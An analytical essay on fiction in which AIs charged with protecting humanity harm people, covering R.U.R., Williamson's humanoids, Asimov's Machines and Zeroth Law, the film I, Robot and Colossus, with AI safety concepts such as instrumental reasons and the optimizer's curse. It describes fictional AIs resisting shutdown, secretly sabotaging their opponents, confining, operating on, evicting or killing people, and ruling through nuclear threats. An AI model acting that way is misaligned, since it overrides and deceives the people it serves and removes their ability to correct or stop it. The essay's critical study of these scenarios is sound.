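# Fiction about AI that protects humanity at the expense of people

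## How protecting humanity can turn against people: the idea and its terms

In some novels, films and television series, the makers of an artificial intelligence (AI) give it the task of keeping people safe or keeping humanity alive, and it goes on to imprison, kill, replace or push aside the people in its care. The American writer Jack Williamson published stories of this kind in the 1940s, and AI researchers published scenarios on related themes in 2025. The term *protective AI* means an AI in a story whose stated task is to keep people safe or humanity alive.

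In these stories, the machine often does what its makers told it to do, or something it can defend as following their instructions, rather than rebelling, as it would in an ordinary robot uprising story. How could a machine built to keep humanity alive endanger people?

### Goals, means and whom the goal is about

Protecting humanity can turn against people partly because of how the task is worded. The *specification problem* is the difficulty of stating a goal so that pursuing it to the letter gives what its author wanted. For example, a child told to clear everything off the bedroom floor might push it all under the bed. AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI safety, finds the same pattern in King Midas, the Sorcerer's Apprentice, the genies of folklore and some Jewish golem stories, where a character gets exactly what he asked for and fails to foresee the consequences.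 An order to prevent injury leaves out that people like to climb, drink and leave home, and an order to keep humanity alive leaves out which people, how many, and in what sort of life.

Some critics reply that today's language models seem to grasp what a speaker means, so a machine clever enough to run a city would be unlikely to misread its orders the way a genie does. AISafety.info describes this as an ongoing dispute. But the child with the bed understood what the parent meant without adopting it as an aim, and a machine could do the same. A story about a protective AI therefore works almost as well if the machine knows that people object.

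A machine may also do things nobody asked for because they help it do what it was asked to do. An *instrumental reason* is a reason to do something because it helps with another goal. A man who wants to visit his sister abroad has an instrumental reason to save money and renew his passport, even if he doesn't care about the passport itself. Money helps with nearly any plan, and a machine would get similar help from electricity, information, control over its surroundings and staying switched on. According to AISafety.info, most fictional AIs that take over the world do so as a step towards their final goal.

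A kind goal does not make a machine safe. A machine cannot protect anyone while it is off, and it can protect people better if it controls the ports and power stations. An operator who tries to switch it off therefore counts, under its goal, as a danger to everyone it protects. This follows only if the goal doesn't include leaving people in charge. The machine's makers could add that requirement, but they would have to word it, which raises the specification problem again.

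An *aggregate goal* is a goal about humanity as a whole (its survival, number or welfare) rather than about each person, so it can be met at the expense of some people. Suppose a school promises parents a higher average mark, and its four pupils score 40, 60, 70 and 90, an average of 65. If the school expels the weakest pupil, the average rises to just over 73, although nobody has learned anything. A school that had promised to teach each child could not keep its promise this way. It also matters which aggregate the makers choose. If the goal is survival, several thousand people might carry on the species about as surely as eight billion. A crowded and miserable population can meet a target for numbers, and average happiness rises when unhappy people die, even if nobody has become happier.

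Aggregate thinking can be benign. Officials use it to impose quarantines and doctors use it to sort casualties after an earthquake, but they work within limits on what anyone may do to a single patient. A duty to each person is also flawed, because two such duties can conflict. AISafety.info cites Isaac Asimov's story "Liar!", whose robot must hurt somebody whether it tells the truth or hides it.

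### Four routes from protection to harm

The simplest way for protection to turn against people is confinement. People who never drive, swim or go outdoors have fewer accidents, so a machine that measures safety by counting injuries will find that confinement works. The story doesn't need deaths or shortages. The machine's reasoning can even be sound if its goal mentions harm but not liberty, which makes it hard for the characters to argue against.

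The argument for killing some people to save the rest depends on a shortage, and usually on an estimate of *carrying capacity*, the number of people that a given space and its resources can support. For example, a shelter with enough food for its thousand residents for ten years could feed five hundred for twenty. If the air outside will stay poisonous for twenty years, a machine charged with ensuring humanity's survival has an argument for killing five hundred people. But that argument depends on the numbers being right. Perhaps the residents could grow food, the air will clear in twelve years, or some residents would volunteer to take their chances outside. A machine that overlooks any of these possibilities kills people because of a miscalculation.

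A machine can also let the people now alive die and raise others in their place. If its goal concerns the species, children grown from stored embryos satisfy it as well as the present population does, and perhaps better if the machine thinks it can raise them to be wiser. The word "humanity" allows this substitution because it can mean either all the people who exist or a species that continues as its members change.

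The remaining route is *displacement*, in which an AI harms people because it has another use for the land, energy or matter they need, even if it isn't hostile to them. A protective AI might clear a valley of its inhabitants to build the power station that keeps everyone else alive. In the most extreme stories, the machine dismantles the human world but counts the inhabitants as rescued because it has first subjected them to *uploading*, the copying or moving of a human mind into a computer. Whether it has rescued these people or killed them depends on the philosophical question of whether an upload is the same person or only a copy.

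The routes also combine. A machine that confines everyone to one building for their safety may then decide who stays, because the building can support only a limited number of people.

### Butler's letter and Čapek's play

In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter of June 1863 to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, Samuel Butler argued that people were already building the creature that would succeed them as master of the earth. He suggested that human use does for machines what natural selection does for animals and plants. He expected machines to treat people roughly as people treat horses and dogs, which he took to be kindly, and thought that people would probably live better for it. The machines would be kind out of self-interest, because they need people to build, feed and repair them and would fare very badly if mankind died out. That dependence would last only until machines could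 reproduce by themselves, after which they would no longer have this reason to keep people alive. Parts of the letter are a joke (he offers the knob under the bowl of his tobacco pipe as a rudimentary organ), but it closes by calling for "war to the death" against every machine and adds that if people find this impossible, their servitude has already begun.

Karel Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, a Czech play of 1920 that appeared in English in 1923, gave humanity's artificial successors the name "robot" and a reason to revolt. Jordan's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word 'Robot'* traces the word to *robota*, the forced labour of serfs. Bohemia abolished serfdom only in 1848, which was still within living memory, according to Engelsberg Ideas' *Karel Čapek's robots took on a life of their own*. Čapek's Robots are made of artificial flesh, not metal. Harry Domin, who manages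 the factory, promises that they will end poverty and drudgery within ten years. Ten years later, governments have armed them, human births have stopped, and the Robots kill everyone on earth except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands. This detail fits the historian Tobias Higbie's argument in *Why Do Robots Rebel?* (2012) that audiences of the early 1920s saw the Robots as workers and connected their revolt with the strikes and revolutions then under way. Labour partisans tended to identify with the Robots, while mainstream reviewers sided with the humans. The robot became a mechanical emblem of automation and lost jobs only later. Popular Science's *Robots Are Evil* treats the whole tradition of the killer robot as a misreading of a play about class war. That seems too strong, because Jordan quotes Čapek telling a London paper that "the product of the human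 brain has escaped the control of human hands", which is a remark about technology as well as about bosses.

### Judged harmful, or merely in the way

The characters in *R.U.R.* disagree about why they are about to die, and their disagreement shows the difference between two motives that readers of later stories often confuse.

In their manifesto, the Robots declare man an enemy and a parasite, and order all Robots to kill every man and woman but save the factories, railways, mines and raw materials. Dr Gall, a company scientist, blames himself because he secretly made some Robots more like people and thinks they learned to hate. Busman, the business manager, disagrees because Gall altered only a few hundred Robots, about one in a million. He thinks the sheer number of Robots doomed mankind, and the company made so many because customers kept ordering them.

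The end of human births is even closer to displacement. Births stop before the revolt, and no Robot decides that they should. Gall connects this with people "becoming superfluous" now that Robots do the work, but when Helena, Domin's wife, asks him why no more children are being born, he admits that nobody knows. The explanation is weak, but the end of births still works well as a picture of people losing their place without anyone wishing them ill.

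The physicist Stephen Hawking compared the danger from AI to an engineer who floods a valley for a hydroelectric scheme and may drown an anthill without disliking ants. AISafety.info reports that many people in the field avoid comparisons with *The Terminator* because audiences see its computer as malicious, when indifference is the more likely problem.

The difference affects how people could protect themselves. If a machine has concluded that people are harmful, they can, at least in principle, dispute the evidence or change their behaviour. Better behaviour would not help the ants, which would need an engineer who gave some weight to anthills when planning the dam, or one who was unable to build it.

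A protective AI can condemn people in the name of protecting them. It might reason that because people start wars and wars kill people, people must lose the power to start wars. It can reach this conclusion without hatred, because it is judging the danger that some people pose to others. Even if it is right about the danger, it may be wrong about what the danger permits.

### What "limited space" means

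Shortage of room drives many of these plots, but the shortages are of different kinds.

Land sets the most flexible limit, because irrigation, better crops and taller buildings all raise the number of people a region can support. A machine that treats this year's harvest as a permanent limit will therefore conclude too soon that there are too many people. A sealed city has a stricter limit because everyone inside shares the same air and water, and once the city is full, each birth requires a death or a departure. On a ship or in an evacuation, places are limited and somebody decides once, at boarding, who gets them.

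People and the machine compete directly for energy, since electricity that runs computers can't also heat homes. Matter for computing is the worst case. A sufficiently capable machine might in principle turn almost any material into processors, including soil, seawater and human bodies. The other shortages end when everybody has enough, but a machine that always has a use for more computation may never have enough.

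Eliminating competitors does not necessarily end a shortage, either. In the epilogue to *R.U.R.*, a year after the massacre, the Robots report a billion tons of coal dug and nine million spindles turning. They have run out of room for their goods, which they made for future generations of Robots. But no more Robots can be made because Helena has burned the formula, and the existing ones will all wear out within twenty years.

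Their leader, Radius, therefore offers Alquist living Robots to dissect in search of the secret, first a hundred and then a thousand. He offers them only as a number until Alquist picks Radius himself. Radius asks, "Why should I be chosen?" but then agrees to go. (In the Czech text, another Robot, Damon, has this exchange. The English translator combined the two Robots, according to Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*.) The humans had faced a similar choice in the previous act. Domin asked whether some thirty people on the island might trade the formula for their escape, at the risk of enslaving mankind, and most of his colleagues voted to trade it.

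### Four questions for each case

The stories can be compared on four points: what the makers told the machine, what it inferred from that, what was scarce, and whether the fault lay in the instruction, the factual premises or the machine's own values.

The last of these needs care, because the same deaths can have different causes. In the shelter example, if the makers ordered the machine to get as many people as possible through twenty years, and there was too little food for everyone, then killing five hundred may be what the order required, and the fault is in the order. If the residents could have grown enough to eat, the machine acted on a false premise, and better information would have saved them. But suppose the machine was ordered to keep every resident alive and knew the stores were ample, yet killed half the residents because it preferred a quieter shelter. Rewording the order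 would not have helped, because the machine never shared its makers' purpose in giving it.

None of this shows how likely such events are. AISafety.info warns against generalising from fictional evidence, which means treating made-up events as evidence of what is likely, and recommends treating such stories as illustrations, not arguments. A story can still show whether a machine's conclusion follows from its instructions and circumstances.

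*R.U.R.* is a first test of the questions, although its Robots were told to work and had no duty to protect anyone. They inferred that masters who only give orders are parasites. Very little was scarce when the trouble began. In the first act, Busman boasts that bread has fallen to two cents a pound. Gall blames the values he altered, while Busman blames the company's order book.

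## Williamson's humanoids, Asimov's Machines and the film I, Robot

Unlike Čapek's Robots, which only had to work, the robots in Jack Williamson's long story "With Folded Hands" (Astounding Science Fiction, July 1947) also have to look after people. These robots, called humanoids, are small, black and graceful, and a single great brain on the planet Wing IV controls them all. Each wears a name plate with their rule, the Prime Directive: "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm."

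### From service to surgery

The humanoids take over the town of Two Rivers by offering better value than anyone else. They open a showroom, give free trials, and ask people to sign over their property in return for service. Underhill, who sells an older and clumsier kind of robot, first meets them one afternoon and faces ruin by the next. A customer wants her money back, and one of his salesmen resigns because his new humanoid has told him he no longer has to work. The bank, which now holds a large deposit from the humanoids, refuses Underhill another loan and threatens him with bankruptcy. When he says he would rather run his own business and take care of himself, a humanoid replies that the Prime Directive makes this impossible.

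The directive contains three commands (serve, obey and guard) and doesn't say which comes first. If "obey" came first, the humanoids would have to leave Underhill alone, since he has told them what he wants. They put "guard" first, which leads to their prohibitions. After Underhill drives through a stop light, a humanoid tells him that driving is too dangerous for human beings and that every car will soon have a humanoid driver. It adds that the town will need no police once the humanoids completely supervise everyone. According to *Perfect Servants* (Stoddard, 2006), Underhill's wife also may not cook, because kitchens contain sharp tools and hot surfaces, or read novels, because novels are about unhappy people in dangerous situations.

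Most of these bans address real dangers, such as kitchen burns and car crashes. But the directive sets no acceptable level of danger, so the humanoids can always find something else to forbid. According to Kirkus Reviews' summary of *The Humanoids*, they end up forbidding anything "dangerous, exciting, or new".

The ban on novels shows that the humanoids also count unhappiness as a harm, but their bans make people unhappy. They could cure a frustrated man by giving back his car and his kitchen, but then he might hurt himself. Altering his brain removes the unhappiness without bringing back the danger, so by their rule surgery is the better cure. According to Stoddard, the operation removes the impulse to rebel and even the memory of rebellion.

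The most important patient is Sledge, an old man who lodges with the Underhills. He invented the humanoids after a war fought with weapons based on his discoveries. By then he distrusted people so much that he built the central brain to resist all tampering, including his own. With Underhill's help, he makes a device to switch off the Prime Directive from a distance, but it fails. According to Writing Atlas' plot summary, *With Folded Hands*, the humanoids then treat Sledge in hospital and say that a brain tumour had made him imagine he was their creator. On the drive home, Underhill assures his humanoid chauffeur that he is perfectly happy and needs no operation.

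The directive doesn't require the humanoids to protect themselves. Stoddard points out that they do so anyway, because they couldn't serve or guard anyone if they let people destroy them. Sledge strengthened this instrumental reason by leaving nobody with the authority to change the directive.

### Where the story came from

Williamson wrote the story just after the Second World War. The shadow of the atomic bomb had fallen over science fiction by then, he told Larry McCaffery in *An Interview with Jack Williamson* (1991). He was thinking about well-intentioned inventions that turn out disastrously. He also had an abandoned fragment about an astronaut whose robot companion could stand heat, radiation and gravity better than he could. This gave him the theme he wrote in his notes, that "the perfect machine would prove to be perfectly destructive".

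Williamson later noticed another source for the story in his early childhood. He spent his first three years on a remote ranch in the mountains of Mexico, where his mother was afraid of kidnappers, mountain lions and scorpions. His father built a crib, and his mother kept him in it past the age when he needed to crawl. Williamson said this left him with a "deep seated distrust of benevolent protection", made worse because he loved the people who were overprotecting him and couldn't hate them. He gave this explanation some forty years after writing the story, and after two spells of psychoanalysis, so it is better evidence of how he came to understand the story than of how he wrote it. The explanation does fit the story, though. There really were scorpions on the mud floor, so his mother was right about the danger, but she overlooked a child's need to crawl.

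Williamson planned a tragic ending for his novel *The Humanoids*, in which the humanoids gain psychic powers and use them on everybody. He meant to tell it from the viewpoint of people "who had been brainwashed into thinking they were happy". He told McCaffery that he saw reviews from about fifty newspapers and that no two reviewers read the ending the same way. Kirkus Reviews finds the novel more hopeful than the original story, while Stoddard can't tell whether its apparent approval of the humanoids is sincere or grimly ironic. The confusion is understandable, because once a machine can alter people's minds, or frighten them as it frightens Underhill, their saying that they are happy is no longer evidence that it treats them well.

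### Asimov's Three Laws

Isaac Asimov disliked stories in which robots turn on their makers, and he set out rules to prevent it. He first stated them in full in "Runaround", a story of 1942. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being, or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. The Second tells it to obey human orders, except where they conflict with the First. The Third tells it to protect its own existence, except where this conflicts with either of the others. (Roger Williams later gave the same laws to Prime Intellect, the computer in a novel of his own.)

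Stoddard argues that Asimov and Williamson start from nearly the same rules but get opposite results, which he attributes to politics. He compares Asimov's robots to government agencies as American liberals of the time saw them, faithful servants of the public, and Williamson's to economic regulation as conservatives saw it, taking away people's choices in the name of their welfare. His later appreciation, *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, treats "With Folded Hands" as an example of how science fiction writers answer one another's stories.

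The political reading explains a good deal, including the humanoids' interest in property deeds, but not how one rule can permit both kinds of robot. The vagueness of the word "harm" is probably enough to explain that. The First Law sets no threshold for how likely or serious a harm must be before a robot has to step in, and a robot that read it strictly would take away people's car keys, as the humanoids do. Asimov knew about this problem. In his "Little Lost Robot", also from 1947, men at a research base work for short periods in mild radiation, and the robots keep rushing in to rescue them. The management then orders some robots without the half of the First Law that forbids inaction, which causes other trouble.

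### "The Evitable Conflict"

In the last story of Asimov's *I, Robot* (1950), the First Law applies to everyone at once. In 2052, four enormous computers, the Machines, plan the economies of four regions with a combined population of 3.3 billion. War, famine and unemployment have ended. The Machines count as robots, so the Three Laws bind them, but no human can check them, because mathematicians developed them in ten steps, using each electronic brain to help design a more complicated one.

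Then small things go wrong. World Steel produces 20,000 tons too much. A canal in Mexico falls two months behind, a Spanish mercury mine misses its targets, and a food plant in China lays people off. Deseret News (2026) describes the Machines as "starting to glitch". These problems worry Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government. When he asks one of the Machines about the steel, it answers, "The matter admits of no explanation."

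Byerley considers the possible causes. The research director says the Machines can't be broken because they correct themselves. One of Byerley's deputies says nobody can have fed them false data, because a Machine rejects any figure that clashes with its other data, such as an average July temperature of 57 degrees Fahrenheit in Iowa. Byerley concludes that people must be ignoring the Machines' instructions. He finds that men connected with each of the troubled businesses belong to the Society for Humanity, a group that resents taking orders from computers. He decides they are trying to discredit the Machines, and he plans to outlaw the society and dismiss its members, although he admits this would restrict some civil liberties.

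Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour, tells him he has it backwards. When an executive disobeys a Machine, it adds this to its data and adjusts. A manager who regularly makes five per cent more steel than planned will soon get a target about five per cent too low, and will then produce the right amount while thinking he has defied the Machine. Disobedience therefore can't sabotage the plan. If the Machines and their data are also sound, they must be making the errors on purpose.

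Calvin gives the Machines a motive by rewording the First Law. Because they serve all people and not any single person, she says, the law becomes: "No Machine may harm humanity; or, through inaction ..." Byerley agrees that economic disruption would harm humanity most, and that the destruction of the Machines is the most likely cause of disruption. The Machines must therefore protect themselves before anything else, for humanity's sake, and they are doing so by easing their opponents out of positions of power.

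The harm to those opponents is slight. Rama Vrasayana, who ran an iodine plant, lost it to a more efficient rival that the Machine never warned him about, and now works for that rival at lower pay. Francisco Villafranca, the canal engineer, no longer runs the project. Calvin says a Machine may hurt a person only "minimally" and "only to save a greater number".

Villafranca's case is less reassuring than Calvin makes it sound. He lost his position after part of the canal cutting caved in. He swore that he had followed the Machine's figures and that it had given him a different answer the first time. If Calvin is right, he may well have been telling the truth, in which case the Machine caused the cave-in to get rid of one engineer. A regional official recalls that nobody died but isn't sure. Either the Machine could predict a landslide precisely enough to know that nobody would be underneath,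 or it accepted some chance of burying the workmen.

Calvin's explanation is also hard to test. She calls it a guess, though one "based on a lifetime's experience with robots". A failing Machine might also give bad advice without explaining it. The best evidence for her view is that the damage keeps affecting members of the society, but Byerley has looked into only a handful of cases. A research director says the Machines can't fail, but he admits that no human can check them.

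Calvin thinks the Machines keep silent because people would be unhappy to learn that they no longer ran their own affairs, and the Machines are not allowed to make people unhappy. Like the humanoids, the Machines treat unhappiness as a harm, but they prevent it by keeping a secret, whereas the humanoids would operate on people's brains. Calvin concedes that nobody knows what humanity's ultimate good is. Perhaps it is a farming society with "less culture and less people", or a caste system, or anarchy. Whichever it is, the Machines will move towards it without telling anyone. Byerley calls this horrible, and Calvin answers that it may be wonderful. Neither mentions that the reworded law doesn't protect any particular number of people.

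### The Zeroth Law and Giskard's doubt

Thirty-five years later, in the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), Asimov turned Calvin's rewording into a formal law. The robot Daneel concludes that there must be a law above the First and calls it the Zeroth Law: a robot may not injure humanity or, through inaction, allow humanity to come to harm. The other three laws hold only where they don't conflict with it.

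Giskard, a robot who can read and adjust human minds, doubts that anyone could apply the Zeroth Law. A robot can see that a man is bleeding, but humanity is an abstraction, and knowing what benefits it would require predicting centuries of history. When two scientists plot to make the Earth's crust radioactive, Giskard could stop them, but he lets a slow version of the plot go ahead because he believes that people forced to leave the planet will settle the galaxy and be better off. His brain can't bear having done great harm for a benefit he can't confirm, and he shuts down after passing his powers to Daneel.

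The Machines in the earlier story never show this kind of doubt, perhaps because readers know them only through other people's guesses. Giskard's doubt destroys him because the First Law still applies to him. A robot that cared only about the total benefit to humanity would have no reason to suffer over the individuals who lose out.

### VIKI

In the film *I, Robot* (2004), directed by Alex Proyas, the villain makes Calvin's argument. The film began as *Hardwired*, a murder mystery by the screenwriter Jeff Vintar that was unrelated to Asimov until the studio gave it his title. In Chicago in 2035, the detective Del Spooner investigates the death of the scientist who wrote the Three Laws. He discovers that VIKI, the computer at the robot manufacturer's headquarters, has taken control of the company's new household robots. The robots order people indoors and attack those who refuse.

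In a speech near the end of the film, VIKI says that people have asked robots to keep them safe, yet they wage wars and poison the Earth, so they "cannot be trusted with [their] own survival". She argues that to protect humanity, some humans must die and the rest must give up some of their freedom. She says that her understanding of the Three Laws has evolved, and Calvin could have said the same about the Machines.

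Changing the genre from a puzzle to an action film makes the harm visible. A viewer who might not care about an engineer's demotion will care about robots in the street breaking down doors. VIKI also states her reasoning, whereas the Machines conceal theirs, so the audience can hear the step from "a human being" to "humanity" in a few sentences. The heroes can now act against the threat too, because VIKI's brain is in one building, and Spooner destroys it.

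The film loses about as much as it gains. Asimov's Machines have ended war and hunger, so Calvin can wonder whether their rule is a good thing. VIKI's plan achieves little besides violence. The film also drops Calvin's limit, that a Machine may hurt people only slightly. Asimov's story leaves readers unsure whether to be frightened, but a film audience doesn't need to work out whether VIKI is right when her robots are hitting people. The use of force even makes her less convincing as a superior intelligence, because she starts a street battle that gives everybody in Chicago a reason to switch her off, whereas the Machines remove their opponents without anyone noticing.

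In *I, Robot*, Spooner hates robots because of a road accident that trapped him and a twelve-year-old girl in sinking cars. A passing robot calculated that he had a 45 per cent chance of survival and she had 11 per cent, so it rescued him although he was shouting at it to save her. Spooner thinks a human being would have tried to save the girl. The robot's choice was right on the odds, and doctors reason the same way when they sort casualties. But the robot had time to save only one of two people who were already drowning, while VIKI applies similar arithmetic to people who would have been safe if she had left them alone.

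### Counting expected lives

VIKI never says how many people must die or how much their deaths would improve humanity's chances of survival, so nobody in the film can check her conclusion.

Suppose a machine proposes a plan that will certainly kill 100,000 people, and claims it will cut the chance of human extinction by one percentage point, from 10 per cent to 9. Extinction would kill 8 billion. The usual way to compare a certain loss with an uncertain gain is to multiply the number of lives at stake by the change in probability, which gives the expected number of lives saved:

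0.01 × 8,000,000,000 = 80,000,000

On these figures, the plan saves 800 expected lives for each person it kills. By the same reasoning, the machine could kill nearly 80 million people and still save more expected lives than it took.

All of this depends on the one percentage point of benefit, which the machine has only estimated, whereas the deaths are certain. Each percentage point of error in the estimate amounts to 80 million lives.

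| What the plan really does to the chance of extinction | Expected lives saved | Result after subtracting the 100,000 killed |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts it by 1 point | 80,000,000 | 79,900,000 saved |
| Cuts it by 0.00125 points | 100,000 | Break-even |
| Leaves it unchanged | 0 | 100,000 lost |
| Raises it by 0.1 points | −8,000,000 | 8,100,000 lost |

If the true risk after the killings is 10 per cent rather than 9, the machine has killed 100,000 people for nothing. If it is 10.1 per cent, perhaps because the killings set off a war, the plan will lose more than 8 million expected lives. An error of about one percentage point is enough to erase the plan's benefit, and that would be a small error for any forecast about the survival of the species, since there are no past human extinctions to check it against.

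A defender of the machine could reply that the true benefit might just as well be two points as zero, so if the estimates are right on average, the expected gain of 80 million is right too. This is mathematically correct, but it doesn't help much if the machine picked its plan because the estimate was high. Suppose it examines 1,000 drastic plans, none of which would change the risk, and its estimates scatter around the truth with a standard deviation of half a point. By chance alone, about 23 of those plans will appear to cut the risk by a point or more, and the machine will choose one of these worthless plans. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. A careful machine could correct for it by lowering its highest estimates, but with so little evidence the correction would have to be severe.

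The number of lives at stake makes this worse. With 8 billion lives at stake, a claimed benefit of a hundredth of a percentage point comes to 800,000 expected lives, which is still enough to justify the killing. An error of less than a hundredth of a percentage point would reverse that conclusion, and it is hard to imagine what evidence could rule out such a small error.

### The law, the forecast and the missing duty

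The humanoids' fault lies in their instruction. Their forecasts are mostly good, so better information would not make them less protective. People do burn themselves in kitchens, for example. The humanoids attend to each person separately, day and night, rather than sacrificing a few people for the many, so a duty to individuals is evidently not enough to make a machine safe. Their directive requires them to keep each person safe but gives that person no say in the matter. Putting "obey" above "guard" would have saved Underhill's business, but it might also have let him order a humanoid to hurt his neighbour, which is why Asimov ranked obedience second. The directive needed a narrower change, such as a right for people to refuse protection from risks they take on their own account.

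VIKI's case is different. To conclude that she should kill people, she needs more than the statement that humanity must not come to harm. She also needs a forecast that killing some people will save the rest, and she must have no rule that forbids it.

If VIKI had doubted her forecast as much as it deserved, she would have rejected nearly every plan of this kind. But she would have gone ahead if the forecast had been better, or if she had been more confident in it than the evidence justified. A duty not to kill people who threaten nobody would have held in either case, and it would have left her free to warn governments, mediate in wars or clean up rivers. However, if a plan really would cut the risk by one percentage point, a machine with this duty gives up 80 million expected lives by refusing to carry it out. Some people will find that loss absurd, but others will accept it because they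 can't tell from outside whether a machine that claims to have found such a plan is right, and the machine may not be able to tell either.

The wording of the duty also matters. A ban on killing would stop VIKI, but it wouldn't stop the Machines from wrecking Villafranca's career or quietly steering the world towards a smaller population. Giskard had both safeguards to some degree, since he felt the pull of the First Law and knew his forecast might be wrong, but he still let the Earth become radioactive.

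## Colossus: a defence computer takes command and takes land

Sledge put the humanoids' central brain beyond anyone's reach because he distrusted people. In D. F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966), a government does the same with the computer that controls its nuclear missiles, and announces it as good news. Jones was a naval commander in the Second World War, according to his publisher, Hachette Australia. Joseph Sargent filmed the book as *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970). In both versions the computer, meant to prevent war, takes command of the world by threatening to kill people who disobey it. It also clears an island of its inhabitants to make room for a larger machine.

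### The handover

Colossus lies beneath the Rocky Mountains and runs America's nuclear defences. In the novel, its designer, Charles Forbin, has misgivings, but the president is eager to be rid of the responsibility and tells the world that its defence against attack now rests with a machine. Once it is running, "no human being can touch Colossus", a phrase Kirkus Reviews quoted in January 1967.

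Several critics find this hard to believe. The University of Southern California's page on the film, *Colossus*, calls the president "bizarrely complacent". SFFWorld's *Colossus by D. F. Jones* finds the novel's characters too trusting. The longest analysis of the film's computer, Sci-fi Interfaces' *Colossus / Unity / World Control, the AI*, accepts nearly everything in the plot except that engineers would make the machine impossible to unplug.

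The makers do have a reason for leaving out an off switch. A nuclear deterrent works only if an enemy believes that an attack will bring retaliation. A president might hesitate or give in to blackmail, and a spy might get at the switch, so any way of stopping the machine gives an enemy some hope of avoiding retaliation. Leaving out the switch makes the deterrent stronger, but it also makes any mistake in the machine permanent. The makers accept that risk before they have seen how Colossus behaves in service, although they could have kept a switch for the first year and removed it later.

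### Bargaining with missiles

Colossus has been running for only a short time when it detects Guardian, a similar Soviet computer, and asks to communicate with it. Forbin is surprised because he didn't build a machine that could ask for things, but he agrees because the request seems to fit Colossus's mission of preventing war. Talking to Guardian does serve that mission, because if the computers that control the two sides' missiles cooperate, neither country can attack the other.

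In the film, the computers begin with multiplication tables, reach calculus in less than an hour and soon produce a new statement about gravitation. Neither government can keep up, and both fear for their secrets, so they agree to cut the line. The computers respond by launching missiles at each other's countries. In the novel, the computers refuse to shoot the missiles down until the leaders restore the link, and the explosions still kill thousands. In the film, the leaders give in too late to save a Russian town. Sci-fi Interfaces points out that the Russians were trying to reconnect Guardian and ran out of time.

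Colossus's threats work because Forbin's team can't switch it off or threaten it in return. If they refuse a demand, it may destroy a city, and it risks nothing by making one. Once it has shown that it will fire, it can demand cameras around Forbin, a voice for itself and the execution of Guardian's designer. But a threat can only change what people choose to do. The Russians had already chosen to obey, so killing them didn't make anyone more obedient, except perhaps by warning everyone else that Colossus doesn't accept excuses.

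Forbin still looks for a way to fight back. He persuades Colossus that his colleague Cleo Markham is his mistress and that they need privacy, which lets her carry messages to the others. Colossus asks how many nights a week he requires. When he says every night, Colossus reminds him of the difference between wanting and requiring, and he settles for four.

In the novel, the plotters disable warheads during routine maintenance. Colossus notices, sets off one of the warheads in its silo and destroys Los Angeles with a Soviet missile. Colossus retaliates less severely in the film, where, according to TCM's *The Forbin Project*, it blows up missile sites in both countries and orders the execution of two technicians who helped try to overload it.

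### Clearing the island

Colossus also wants a more advanced computer built on an island. In the novel, it chooses the Isle of Wight, off the south coast of England, and evicts the residents. The film moves the project to Crete. Colossus prints out the designs and demands that the population leave immediately, according to a synopsis by Young. Feo Amante's *Colossus* recounts that Forbin asks how anyone is supposed to relocate half a million people.

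This is a plain case of displacement, because the islanders haven't plotted against Colossus. Like the ants in Hawking's comparison, they are in the way, though they get notice to leave.

It is less clear why Colossus needs a whole island. Crete covers about 8,300 square kilometres, more than twenty times the area of the Isle of Wight, and even a very large computer would fit in a corner of either. Security is a likely reason. The sea is an easy border to watch, and saboteurs would have no local population to hide among. If so, Colossus removes the islanders more to keep people away from its new machine than to free up land.

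Preventing war does not justify the eviction either. RetroZap's *Colossus* quotes the computer's announcement that it has already achieved the purpose people built it for. In its closing speech, it says it will extend itself into more machines devoted to "the wider fields of truth and knowledge", which is a different purpose. The possible defence that a cleverer computer would keep the peace more reliably and cure diseases sooner applies to every machine Colossus might ever want to build, so it would justify clearing the next island as well.

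The sequel, *The Fall of Colossus* (1974), begins with Forbin standing on his terrace on a misty morning, thinking that the locals would have said it was going to be a scorcher. The next line is "There were no locals left on the Isle of Wight." BingeBooks' *The Fall of Colossus* reproduces the passage, which then immediately returns to Forbin enjoying the sun and the breeze.

### What Colossus offers

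In the film's closing speech, broadcast to the world, Colossus offers people a choice between "the peace of plenty and content" and "the peace of unburied death". It promises to end famine, overpopulation and disease if they obey, but doesn't say how it would reduce the population. It admits killing thousands of people, but says this was necessary to establish control and to prevent millions of deaths later. It tells people that freedom is an illusion, that they will lose only their pride, and that being dominated by Colossus will hurt their pride less than being dominated by other humans.

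The claim about freedom doesn't help Colossus's case. Even if every human decision has causes that nobody chose, and free will is an illusion in that sense, people would still care whether they could live on Crete or criticise Colossus without being shot. In the same speech, Colossus tells people that the choice is theirs, and its threats would be pointless if they couldn't choose.

The comparison of thousands of deaths with millions is harder to dismiss. Sci-fi Interfaces estimates that war has killed between 150 million and a billion people in human history. It suggests that a machine reasoning in numbers would readily accept a million deaths to prevent another billion. It compares Colossus to an adult who is right to snatch a toddler away from a busy road without permission, even though the toddler cries.

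However, the adult can see the traffic, whereas Colossus is forecasting a war that may never happen. The same analysis notes that people avoided nuclear war during the Cold War without a computer to rule them. It credits public education, long negotiation and Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who decided in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was a false alarm. This shows that handing the world to a computer wasn't the only way to survive, though the danger may still have been great and the world may have been lucky.

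The adult also doesn't kill other children to make the toddler behave. In the novel, such killings undermine even the arithmetic, because the city of Los Angeles had about 2.5 million inhabitants in 1960, and a single punishment on that scale could kill as many people as the "millions" in the speech.

### Obedience or misreading?

The Next Reel's *Colossus*, a podcast episode about the film, describes the computer as frightening because it doesn't malfunction. Strange Horizons similarly argues that because people start wars, a computer that has to guarantee peace must control them. Both are right if the computer was told to prevent war, as Colossus says in the film. But in the novel, the president speaks of defending the nation and the free world.

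Before the handover, defending the United States and preventing war would have seemed to amount to the same thing, since a strong deterrent was supposed to do both. The two instructions differ once Colossus controls the missiles on both sides. Destroying Los Angeles would violate an instruction to defend the United States but not one to prevent war, provided that "war" means fighting between countries and doesn't cover a machine dropping nuclear weapons on civilians.

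So Colossus strictly obeys the order to prevent war but breaks the order to defend the country. On the first reading, most of the fault lies in the instruction. Colossus's makers wanted peace so that people could stay alive and run their own affairs, but they asked only for peace. They also supplied the method, because a nuclear deterrent is a threat to kill enormous numbers of people unless others behave. Colossus extends that threat from the enemy to everybody, including its makers.

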